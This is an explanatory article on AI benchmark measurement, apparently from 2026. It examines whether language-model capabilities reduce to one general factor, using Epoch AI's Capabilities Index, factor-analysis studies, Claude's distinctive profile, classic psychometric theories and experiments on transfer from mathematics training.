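The published index uses a scale that is easier to read. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Globaia, the best score has risen from 122, for GPT-4 in March 2023, to 174. Epoch AI reported in its November 11 newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

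Progress sped up in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. A line rising at that rate from o1-mini, one of those first models, would have reached about 167 by November 2026. Fable 5.2 is therefore roughly half a year ahead of that line.

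Small differences in ECI mean little. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, at 156.3, but the 90% interval for each is more than 10 points wide. A model can also score very differently on different benchmarks, even within one subject. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini, which has an ECI of about 142, got 78% on a mock version of an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

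The formula partly addresses Brock's complaint that nobody has shown that equal steps on an intelligence scale are equal amounts of intelligence. It gives the steps a definite meaning: on any one benchmark, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, wherever on the scale it occurs. But this constant factor comes from the researchers' choice of curve, and a different S-shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

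The index also can't show whether AI is better at mathematics than at software, or how either compares with human ability, because it rates a benchmark's difficulty for AI models, not for people. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics and software. A model with a general ECI of 155 might have a mathematics ECI of 160, meaning that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. This doesn't show that the model is better at mathematics than at software in any absolute sense, because Epoch AI scales all the versions to the same level. If every AI model were superhuman at mathematics and very poor at software, their average scores on the two versions would still be about the same. Measuring jaggedness requires human scores, as in the index that Morris and colleagues proposed.

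### Two abilities instead of one

As long as the slopes are positive, the ECI's formula gives the model with the higher *C* the higher score on every benchmark, so it never predicts crossed rankings. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real models break this rule and suggest versions with several abilities as future work. With two abilities, the usual formula would be

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*α*₁*C*₁ + *α*₂*C*₂ − *d*)))

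Each model now has two abilities, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and each benchmark has one slope for each ability. The last number, *d*, sets how hard the benchmark is overall.

For example, suppose the first ability is for text and the second is for images. Model P has a text ability of 2 and an image ability of 0, and model Q has a text ability of 1 and an image ability of 2. A coding benchmark depends only on text ability and an image benchmark only on image ability, and both have *d* = 1.

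| | Text ability | Image ability | Predicted coding score | Predicted image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Model Q | 1 | 2 | 50% | 73% |

With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the one-ability formula has 255 numbers to estimate and the two-ability formula has 472, both from the same 1,324 scores. A formula with enough abilities would fit any table of scores perfectly, including the random errors, and would predict new scores badly. The case for a second ability therefore depends on how much it improves on the one-ability formula.

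### How to count dimensions

Researchers usually answer this question with principal component analysis. Suppose they test many models on coding, mathematics and image understanding, with one benchmark for each. They first rescale each benchmark's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. Then they find the first component, which is the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from one model to another. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

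Say that coding and mathematics scores correlate at 0.9, and that each correlates with image understanding at 0.6. The components are then as follows.

| | Weight on coding | Weight on mathematics | Weight on image understanding | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 80% |
| Second component | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.86 | 16% |
| Third component | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 3% |

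The first component has similar positive weights on everything, so it looks like general ability. The second is high for models that are better with images than you would expect from their coding and mathematics. The third is the small remaining difference between coding and mathematics.

The 80% is an average over the benchmarks. In this example, the first component accounts for 88% of the variance in coding and in mathematics, but only 64% in image understanding. The differences can be much larger. If nine text benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.9, and a tenth benchmark, on images, is uncorrelated with any of them, the first component accounts for 82% of the total variance but none of the variance in the image scores. So the figure can be about 80% even when the general score doesn't predict performance in one domain at all.

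Factor analysis, a closely related method, splits each benchmark's scores into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, and is meant to explain only the shared part. Some studies therefore report a proportion of the total variance and others a proportion of the common variance, so their figures can't be read together as a trend.

Both methods always produce more components or factors than are worth keeping, because random data also contain accidental patterns. To decide which to keep, researchers can use parallel analysis, in which a program generates many random tables the same size as the real one and measures their components. They keep a real component only if it is bigger than the corresponding component in nearly all the random tables. This helps them avoid mistaking accidental patterns for abilities, but it can also make them miss real abilities. In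 the ten-benchmark example, the image benchmark contributes a component of size 1, because each benchmark has a variance of 1. The second component of a random table is usually bigger than that, so parallel analysis would leave only one factor. It can detect a distinct ability only if at least two benchmarks measure that ability.

### One large factor

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) ran an early large study of 591 models on 12 tests. One factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in test scores, as Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Ilić and Gignac described the models in terms of achievement rather than intelligence because the factor seemed to reflect accumulated knowledge and they found little evidence that the models were skilled at solving unfamiliar problems.

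The same year, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used a few principal components, rather than strictly one, to predict how models would perform without training new models. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, they found that these components explained much of the variation in benchmark scores. Within some families of models, the components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

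Later studies of newer models found a factor at least as large. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark was closely related to it. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance across 12 benchmarks in a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. This is close to the 80% or so that Alexander cites.

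Zhu's snapshot included 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, but the 79.4% comes from only the 96 that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Both studies also drew on the same leaderboard, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent. Zhu left the leaderboard's only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had taken it. As the ten-benchmark example shows, text benchmarks alone can't reveal whether image understanding varies separately from performance on text tasks.

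A simpler measure gives much the same result. Epoch AI ranked the models on each of 17 benchmarks and calculated how closely each pair of rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on method give these two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.) How models rank on a coding test therefore predicts their ranking at mathematics nearly as well as it predicts their ranking on another coding test. Some comparisons include as few as five models.

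None of this establishes that training in one domain improves another.

### Newer models are better at almost everything

The correlation between benchmarks depends heavily on the range of models in a study. If researchers compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025, the newer one will score higher on almost any benchmark, so almost any two benchmarks will appear to be correlated. Epoch AI makes this point about its own correlations. A benchmark that covers only models from the past year may correlate less with others.

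Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that a model's release date predicted and analysing the rest. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain because there were only 96 configurations, and its 95% interval includes zero. In a similar analysis by Krakauer of 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

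Model size has a similar influence. Zhu describes a 2026 analysis in which Ryan Kearns examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of models whose sizes are mostly known. When Kearns adjusted for the scores expected from a model's scale, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Newer models really are better, so adjusting for release date removes real progress along with the coincidence of timing. The adjusted figures show only whether a model that is unusually good at one thing for its age or size tends to be unusually good at others. It does, but less reliably than the unadjusted figures suggest. The adjusted figures matter to a business choosing between two models released in the same month.

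### Do tests of paid work measure something different?

Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks imitate paid work. One is GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and the others test command-line work and the use of software tools over several steps. If these four benchmarks measured a separate ability, an index built mainly from academic questions would be a bad guide to a model's economic usefulness. Zhu used two methods to test whether they do and got opposite answers.

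In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the four benchmarks formed their own factor after adjusting for release date. They did not, as parallel analysis supported only one factor for all 12 benchmarks. The four did group together when Zhu extracted three factors, but the procedure fixed in advance did not justify extracting three.

In the predictive test, a program predicted scores on each benchmark in turn from scores on the other 11. It learned from four-fifths of the models and predicted the scores of the remaining fifth. One version used only each model's average on the other benchmarks, and another used three factors. The average accounted for 77% of the variation in the economic scores. Using three factors raised this to 81% and reduced the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations.

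The tests disagree because they have different standards. Before any adjustment for date, the second component in Zhu's data had a size of 0.91, but it needed to exceed 1.57 to pass parallel analysis. Random data of the same shape reach that size only about 5% of the time. To pass the predictive test, the extra information only has to reduce the error, and even a weak second pattern can do that. Similarly, pupils' marks at a school could be so strongly correlated that no separate talent for languages stands out, but a teacher could still predict a French mark slightly better from the separate marks in Spanish and physics than from their average.

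The predictive result doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special, because three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still available to help predict it. The advantage of three factors also disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these made larger errors overall. The safest reading is that one number captures most of what these benchmarks measure but misses a little structure, and that the benchmarks don't divide cleanly into paid work and exam questions.

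The number of factors a study finds depends a good deal on its rule for counting them, so any claim that AI has exactly one ability, or exactly eight, partly reflects a choice of method. Zhu notes that Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, while Aviya Maimon and colleagues (2026) used a more permissive rule and found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

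### Claude's profile

The clearest sign of a second dimension is what Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, calls "Claudiness". His *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight but captured only about half of the variance. A likely reason for the lower figure is that his benchmarks were more varied, and included video, visual physics and operating a computer.

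The second component had large positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own, such as doing office work or running a factory in a video game. It had negative weights on two visual benchmarks and the hardest level of FrontierMath. Burnham at first took a high value to mean that a model was good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague who saw the list said it simply described Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini, which shows that the component isn't just another measure of general ability.

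In Burnham's own parallel analysis, this component was only borderline significant. Many models also lacked scores on many benchmarks, and he filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have blurred or exaggerated the pattern. But other analyses show a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, than its general ability predicted. On GeoBench, an image benchmark, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better. These analyses share much of their data, so they are not independent confirmations.

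The pattern has lasted through several generations, at least for software. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still do better on software benchmarks than expected from their general ECI. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had mathematics scores within a point of their general ones.

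The label "coding versus vision" would oversimplify this dimension. Two of the benchmarks with large positive weights, OSWorld and OSUniverse, also involve images, because they require a model to operate a computer with a graphical display. Claude was relatively weak on particular visual tasks, such as answering questions about videos, but not on all visual tasks. Subject matter may be a poor guide to which tasks the same models do well on.

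### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while developers were scaling up similar models and fell once they began to specialise. According to the paper's abstract, the first component's share of the variance peaked at 92% in 2023–2024 and fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived. If this is right, a single number is becoming a worse summary of what AI models can do.

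The two figures can't support that conclusion, because the 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from just four, all measured on four benchmarks. Four models are too few for parallel analysis, and Krakauer says that the apparent second factor in that group can't be confirmed. No second factor passed parallel analysis in any group large enough to test.

A better comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models in each period. The share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% for those released between April and September 2024. Each period is short, so general progress over time can't explain much of the difference. The fall may be real, though seven models are still very few. Reasoning models can't have caused it, because the second period ends at about the time the first ones came out.

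Higher scores may also explain the fall in correlations. Models' average score on these benchmarks rose from 59% in the first period to 80% in the second. As scores bunch together near the top, the real differences between models shrink and random errors account for more of the remaining variation in scores. Correlations then fall even if abilities are as closely linked as before. Krakauer discusses how this bunching makes old benchmarks useless, but attributes the fall in correlations to developers specialising.

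The larger studies of 2026 don't suggest that the general factor has collapsed. Haznitrama and colleagues' 75% and Zhu's 79.4% come from many more models, and Zhu tested the leading models of mid-2026, well into the era of reasoning models. But both studies used different benchmarks from Krakauer's, so they can't show whether the general factor's share has fallen slightly since 2023.

### Comparing the newest models

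One number is least reliable for comparing models of similar overall strength, which is when people most want to use it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its single-number index twice in a week, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 lost its lead over GPT-6 Astra even though neither model had changed, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Claude had led by 66 to 61 before the revisions. The first revision removed a science benchmark that was no longer useful and added new tests, which narrowed the lead to 57 to 55. The second added tests of command-line work and workflow automation, and the models tied at 53.

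Although the two models tied, each was far ahead of the other on some tests. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compared them on tests that both companies had run under similar conditions, and on some independent ones.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work at a command line) | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 41.4% | 31.4% |
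| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| OSWorld 2 (operating a computer) | 72.6% | 72.9% |

Astra leads by 12 points on the first benchmark and trails by almost 8 on the third. This reversal is evidence against the pure single-level view, because the gaps are probably too big to be just noise. They are still modest compared with the progress both models represent.

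On FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 scored 56.3%, 65.5% and 69.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On RoboDojo, which involves controlling a simulated two-armed robot, they scored 27.6%, 29.8% and 64.9%. The order is the same on both, as it should be if the scores depend on a single ability. Under the ECI's formula, a steeper slope could explain why the differences on RoboDojo are bigger overall, but it would stretch every difference by the same factor once scores are converted to the logarithm of the odds of success. After that conversion, Astra is about two-thirds of the way from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in coding, but only 7% of the way in robot control. A single ability can't account for both results, so something specific to robot control must have improved between the two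 versions of Fable.

A general score can fail to predict how models do on unusual tasks. Besides their factor analysis, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined results correlated with the models' average on standard benchmarks at 0.86. But one of the tests, a set of picture puzzles that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models at most, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result is only suggestive. The models also did better on a text version of the puzzles, while people did better with pictures, so ranking the two versions by how hard people find them would give the wrong order for AI.

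Developers can also raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) without making it much more useful, by training for the benchmarks that go into the index. Epoch AI sees some evidence that companies releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. Conversely, a highly specialised model may have a low ECI and still be excellent in its own field.

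The most serious limitation of the ECI is its choice of benchmarks. It can include only tests that yield a score between 0 and 1, and such tests are easiest to build where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much since 2024 as progress on the index. Adding more coding and mathematics benchmarks would make the ECI more precise but would not show whether this is true. To find out, researchers would need benchmarks for work such as managing a research budget or scheduling summer camps, scored by people if necessary.

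## Could scores rise together without any transfer?

Scores in different subjects could rise together without any transfer. Suppose three generations of models average 20, 50 and 80 in both mathematics and coding because developers buy new training data for each subject every year. Training in one subject has no effect on the other. Individual models' scores vary randomly around their generation's average, with a standard deviation of 5, and a model that scores above that average in mathematics is no more likely than any other to do so in coding.

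The three generations are 30 points below, level with and 30 points above the overall average of 50, so the variance between generations is (900 + 0 + 900) / 3 = 600. Luck adds 5² = 25, for a total variance of 625 in each subject. Only the differences between generations affect both subjects, so the covariance, which measures how far the two scores vary together, is 600. The correlation is therefore 600/625 = 0.96 even though there is no transfer, and it is zero within any one generation.

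With ten subjects like this, the first principal component would account for 96% of the variance. Comparing only the two newest generations still gives a correlation of 0.90.

Now suppose the developers train their models only in mathematics, and coding improves by the same amount purely through transfer. The averages are again 20, 50 and 80. If the random differences are only chance variation in testing, the correlation is again 0.96 overall and zero within each generation. So a low correlation among models of the same age isn't evidence against transfer either, because adjusting scores for release date removes the gains that came from transfer along with those that didn't.

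### What new models have in common

In real models, scores could rise together without transfer because newer models tend to have better data, better algorithms and more computing power, each of which can raise many scores at once. Zhu found that a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor, and these improvements could explain why.

Growth in computing power alone could make scores on different benchmarks correlate almost perfectly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that scores on two benchmarks each follow an S-shaped curve as the computing power used in pretraining grows. If so, plotting the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds) on one benchmark against those on the other should give roughly a straight line. For example, if ten times as much computing power adds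 1 to the log-odds in law and 2 in chemistry, every gain of 1 in law will come with a gain of 2 in chemistry, whether or not either subject helps the other.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* used this relationship to check for another possible shared cause, that models may have seen the test questions during training. It compared 90 models on MATH-500, an older problem set, and a February 2025 mathematics competition. Models released after the competition scored slightly higher on it than their MATH-500 results predicted, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15). This check can't detect leaks of MATH-500 questions, which could have helped every model.

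A shared cause can affect some abilities more than others. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of a model's size accounted for 81% of the variation in how many facts it had memorised, but only about 50% of the variation in its command of language. Both rose with size, factual knowledge about twice as fast, so they would look correlated in any study that mixed large and small models.

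Companies also have a commercial reason to raise many scores at once. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model had the best score on 19 benchmarks. If a company works on all 19 because it wants to lead in all of them, the scores will rise together even without transfer.

### Thomson's dice

Benchmarks also resemble one another. Most of them require a model to understand written instructions, keep track of a long text and answer in a particular format. A model that improves at these skills will do better on both a law test and a chemistry test without learning any law or chemistry.

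Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, introduced earlier, describes this kind of overlap. If one test draws at random on a proportion *p*₁ of the mind's many small, independent elements and another draws on a proportion *p*₂, the expected correlation between them is

*r* = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

as Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, explains. If each test uses 60% of the elements, the expected correlation is 0.6, although no general ability exists. A broad test that uses 90% and a narrow one that uses 40% would also correlate at 0.6.

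Thomson first made the argument with dice. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), he and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys, and added up different selections of the dice to give each boy scores on ten "tests". Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five. Charles Spearman's statistical criterion was supposed to equal about 1 when a general factor was present. For the dice scores, it averaged 1.04. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand boys to tell his arrangement apart from one with a real general factor.

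He had chosen the overlaps deliberately. A later version used random selections, and *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) describes a computer simulation of it with 1,000 people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. In the first run, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard check showed no need for a second factor. The average over a thousand runs was 29%. According to the essay, the simulated scores fit a single factor too well, since real intelligence tests need more than one.

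Thomson insisted that he had not disproved general ability, only shown that Spearman's calculations couldn't establish it. One objection psychologists have raised to his theory is that repeating digits forwards and backwards ought to use many of the same elements, but scores on the two tasks are only modestly correlated. Tredoux argues that an element that can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, so the theory replaces one *g* with many smaller ones.

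That is a fair objection to Thomson's account of the mind, but it doesn't settle whether training transfers. Suppose the mathematics and coding tests each use 60% of the elements, and training improves every element the mathematics test uses by the same amount. Then 60% of the elements coding uses will improve, so coding will gain 60% as much as mathematics. If training instead improves only elements that coding doesn't use, coding won't improve at all. The correlation before training is 0.6 in both cases.

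### Abilities that help each other grow

Another explanation is that transfer produces the general factor. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) borrows this idea from ecology, where species that benefit one another tend to flourish together, and calls it mutualism. The paper suggests, for example, that a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make the memory more efficient.

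In their model, ability *i* has a level *x*ᵢ and a limit *K*ᵢ, which is the level it would reach without any help. It grows at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

The first part is ordinary growth, which slows as the ability approaches its limit. The second part is help from the other abilities, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. The number *a*ᵢ sets the speed of growth. Growth stops when

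*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3 and were independent of each other. Every *M*ᵢⱼ was 0.05. An average person's abilities then settle at 12, because 12 = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. The results looked much the same in another simulation, where the abilities did not help each other but their limits correlated at 0.5.

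The two simulations differ in how training one ability affects the others. In the mutualism simulation, raising one ability's limit by 1 raises that ability by about 1.14 and each of the others by about 0.19, a sixth as much. In the other simulation, the same change raises that ability by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a transfer ratio of either one-sixth or zero.

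Here is how the explanations compare when a developer adds training only in mathematics.

| Explanation | Why scores correlate | Effect on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Shared causes | Each generation gets more data, computing power and investment in every domain | None |
| Sampling | Tests draw on some of the same elements | Improves if the training improves shared elements |
| Mutualism | Abilities help each other grow | Improves, but usually by less than mathematics |
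| A single general level | Every test measures the same ability | Improves as much as mathematics |

These explanations can also be true at the same time. A language model might learn habits of careful reasoning from mathematics that help it write code, while its developer buys large amounts of code to train it on.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do completely different work to improve each one. They do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

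Scores would rise together under either model, whether because a single general ability raises them all or because customers demand improvement across domains. The models' predictions would differ only if developers stopped working on some domain.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was superhuman at the game and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent world. Early language models fit the deep world, because training them to predict fairly unselected web text was enough for them to beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

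Burnham takes Claude's distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Their weakness in mathematics has since shrunk, but this could have happened in either world. Anthropic may have started to work on mathematics, or its models may have become more capable in general.

He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to spend this money if general training were enough. But a developer might pay for practice in insurance because it is the quickest way to improve a model at insurance, even if the practice also helps the model with accounting.

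### Separating size from ability

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either correlates with scores on a history test. If they don't, there is no evidence that the tests measure mathematics in particular. AI benchmarks meet the second requirement only narrowly, since Epoch AI found correlations nearly as high between categories as within them.

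Model size is one reason scores on unrelated tests might rise together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied the scores of 4,395 openly available models of known size on 19 sets of puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm or tracking objects that people swap. For each set, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from its size, then subtracted the prediction from the real score. The remainder shows how good the model is for its size. For example, if models of a certain size typically score 60, one that scores 70 has a remainder of 10.

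This adjustment lowered the average correlation by about a quarter. The remaining correlation could reflect a general ability or other shared causes, such as the amount of training text, which may differ greatly between models of the same size. Many of the models are also closely related. When David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used an earlier version of the same leaderboard, they cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones, while Kearns kept nearly all the models in the later version.

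Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance the puzzles share. In a new statistical model that accounts for size and uses S-shaped curves instead of straight lines, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%.

But Kearns also tried the S-shaped curves without including size, and the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. Changing the curve seems to have split the dominant factor, so the split is not evidence that the factor was only size. The new model also predicted scores on hidden puzzles better on average than principal components did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Kearns acknowledges that none of this can establish what causes the scores.

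### What a defender of the single level can say

This shows only that scores could rise together without transfer. Defenders of the single-level view can point out that language models did gain many skills that nobody targeted. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, for translation. They later found that training larger versions on internet text made them better at answering questions, summarising and many other tasks.

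This is good evidence that one kind of training can improve many abilities, but weaker evidence that the abilities improved each other. The internet contains translations, summaries and answers to questions, so a model could have learned each skill from examples of that skill, even though nobody was aiming at those skills.

The second argument is that a general score helps to predict results on tests that weren't used to calculate it. In Zhu's study, models' average on the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in their scores on tests of paid work, as mentioned earlier, while their release dates and sizes accounted for only 46%. The general score therefore contains information that age and size don't. Kearns describes how Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used seven benchmarks, and only the results of weaker models, to predict how stronger models would do on more complex tasks.

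Such predictions are useful, but they would also succeed in the contingent world. Zhu hid the scores from a prediction program, but developers could still have worked on the tasks. A company improving its model at everything would have worked on paid tasks too, so its average on other benchmarks would predict its score on those tasks well.

### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

Researchers could rule out computing power as the explanation by comparing models that used equal amounts of it, but they would have to interpret the results carefully. Suppose several developers start with the same model and each has 100 units of training to divide between mathematics and coding. Each unit raises the score in its own subject by 1 point and the score in the other by half a point.

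| Training added | Gain in mathematics | Gain in coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| All in mathematics | 100 | 50 |
| Half in each | 75 | 75 |
| All in coding | 50 | 100 |

Among the three models with equal training, the correlation between the subjects is −1, because more training in one subject means less in the other. Half of every gain transfers, but only a comparison with the untrained model shows this. Someone who saw only the other three might conclude that the two abilities conflict.

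For leaderboard data, Zhu tried adjusting for computing power as well as release date, but the 58 models with known computing power were too few for a firm conclusion. Adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share of the common variance by 16.5 percentage points, and adjusting for both lowered it by 9.3, so adding computing power did not account for more of the general factor. Zhu also describes a stricter test that the study didn't run, in which all four benchmarks of paid work are hidden at once so that none can help predict the others.

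Burnham proposes testing models on something unusual that they can't have seen in training, and checking whether the results follow their general scores. Outsiders don't know what the models saw, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. The choice of tests may also be biased, because a benchmark on which the best models do badly attracts more attention than one on which they do as well as expected.

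Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by training the models themselves. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes a method in which they train a model on one dataset and test it on several others. They use the model's performance on the training dataset to predict its score on each of the other tests, subtract that prediction from the actual score, and check whether the remainders are correlated across tests. Any remaining correlation can't be due simply to better models doing better everywhere. To measure transfer itself, they would also need the model's score on each test before training.

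## Does training on mathematics or code make a model better at anything else?

Training a language model on mathematics often makes it better at other subjects, though it usually improves less in them than in mathematics. Some training methods make it worse at other things, and the result probably also depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems in different ways. The model, Qwen3-14B-Base, is openly available and has 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

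One copy learned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards each correct final answer. Two others learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The larger model had reasoned at length before answering in one set of solutions and answered more directly in the other.

Huan and colleagues then gave every copy twelve tests. Four were in mathematics, four needed other kinds of reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exam questions), and four needed little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage. The average scores, in percent, were as follows.

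| | Before training | Imitating long solutions | Imitating direct solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the second row, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the mathematics average by 26 points, the other reasoning tests by 21 and the remaining tests by 8. Training the model to imitate long solutions raised the mathematics average almost as much, but lowered scores by 25 points on the tests that need little reasoning.

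The gain of 21 points is misleading, because most of it comes from the planning test. Before training, the model got 11% of that test's multiple-choice questions right, which is worse than guessing. All three trained copies got between 65% and 69%. When a model scores below chance, it is often because its answers aren't in the form the scoring program requires, so the training probably improved the model's answer format more than its planning. On the other three reasoning tests, the copy trained by reinforcement learning gained 15 points in science, 11 in programming and 3 on medical questions, an average of 9.5.

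That is a little over a third of the gain in mathematics. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it is clearly between the 0 predicted by the strict tributary model and the 1 predicted by the pure single-level view.

### A measure of transfer

Huan and colleagues summarise their results with a transferability index. For each test, they calculate the relative gain:

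relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They average the relative gains within each group of tests, then divide by the average for mathematics:

index = 100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The index is positive if the model got better at other things as it improved at mathematics, and negative if it got worse at them.

The copy trained by reinforcement learning had relative gains of 3.285, 3.086, 0.454 and 0.211 on the four mathematics tests, an average of 1.759. Its relative gains on the tests that need little reasoning were 1.820, 0.093, 0.012 and 0.140, an average of 0.516. The index is therefore 100 × 0.516 / 1.759, or 29.3.

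Dividing by the starting score gives a lot of weight to tests on which the model started with a low score. The 1.820 comes from CoQA, a set of questions about passages, on which the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

The index also becomes extreme when the model barely improves at mathematics. On these tests, the copy that imitated direct solutions lost 17 points and has an index of −250, while the copy that imitated long solutions lost 25 points and has an index of −41. The first copy's index is worse only because its gain in mathematics was so small, so the sign of the index is more informative than its size.

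### The survey of published models

Huan and colleagues also evaluated more than 20 open-weight models that other developers had trained to reason. They list indices for 15 models, including one they fine-tuned themselves. On the tests that need little reasoning, all nine models trained by imitation have a negative index, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning have a positive one.

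According to the paper's abstract, most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains to other domains. Among the 15 models listed, this is true only on tests that need little reasoning. On reasoning tests outside mathematics, 14 of the 15 have a positive index.

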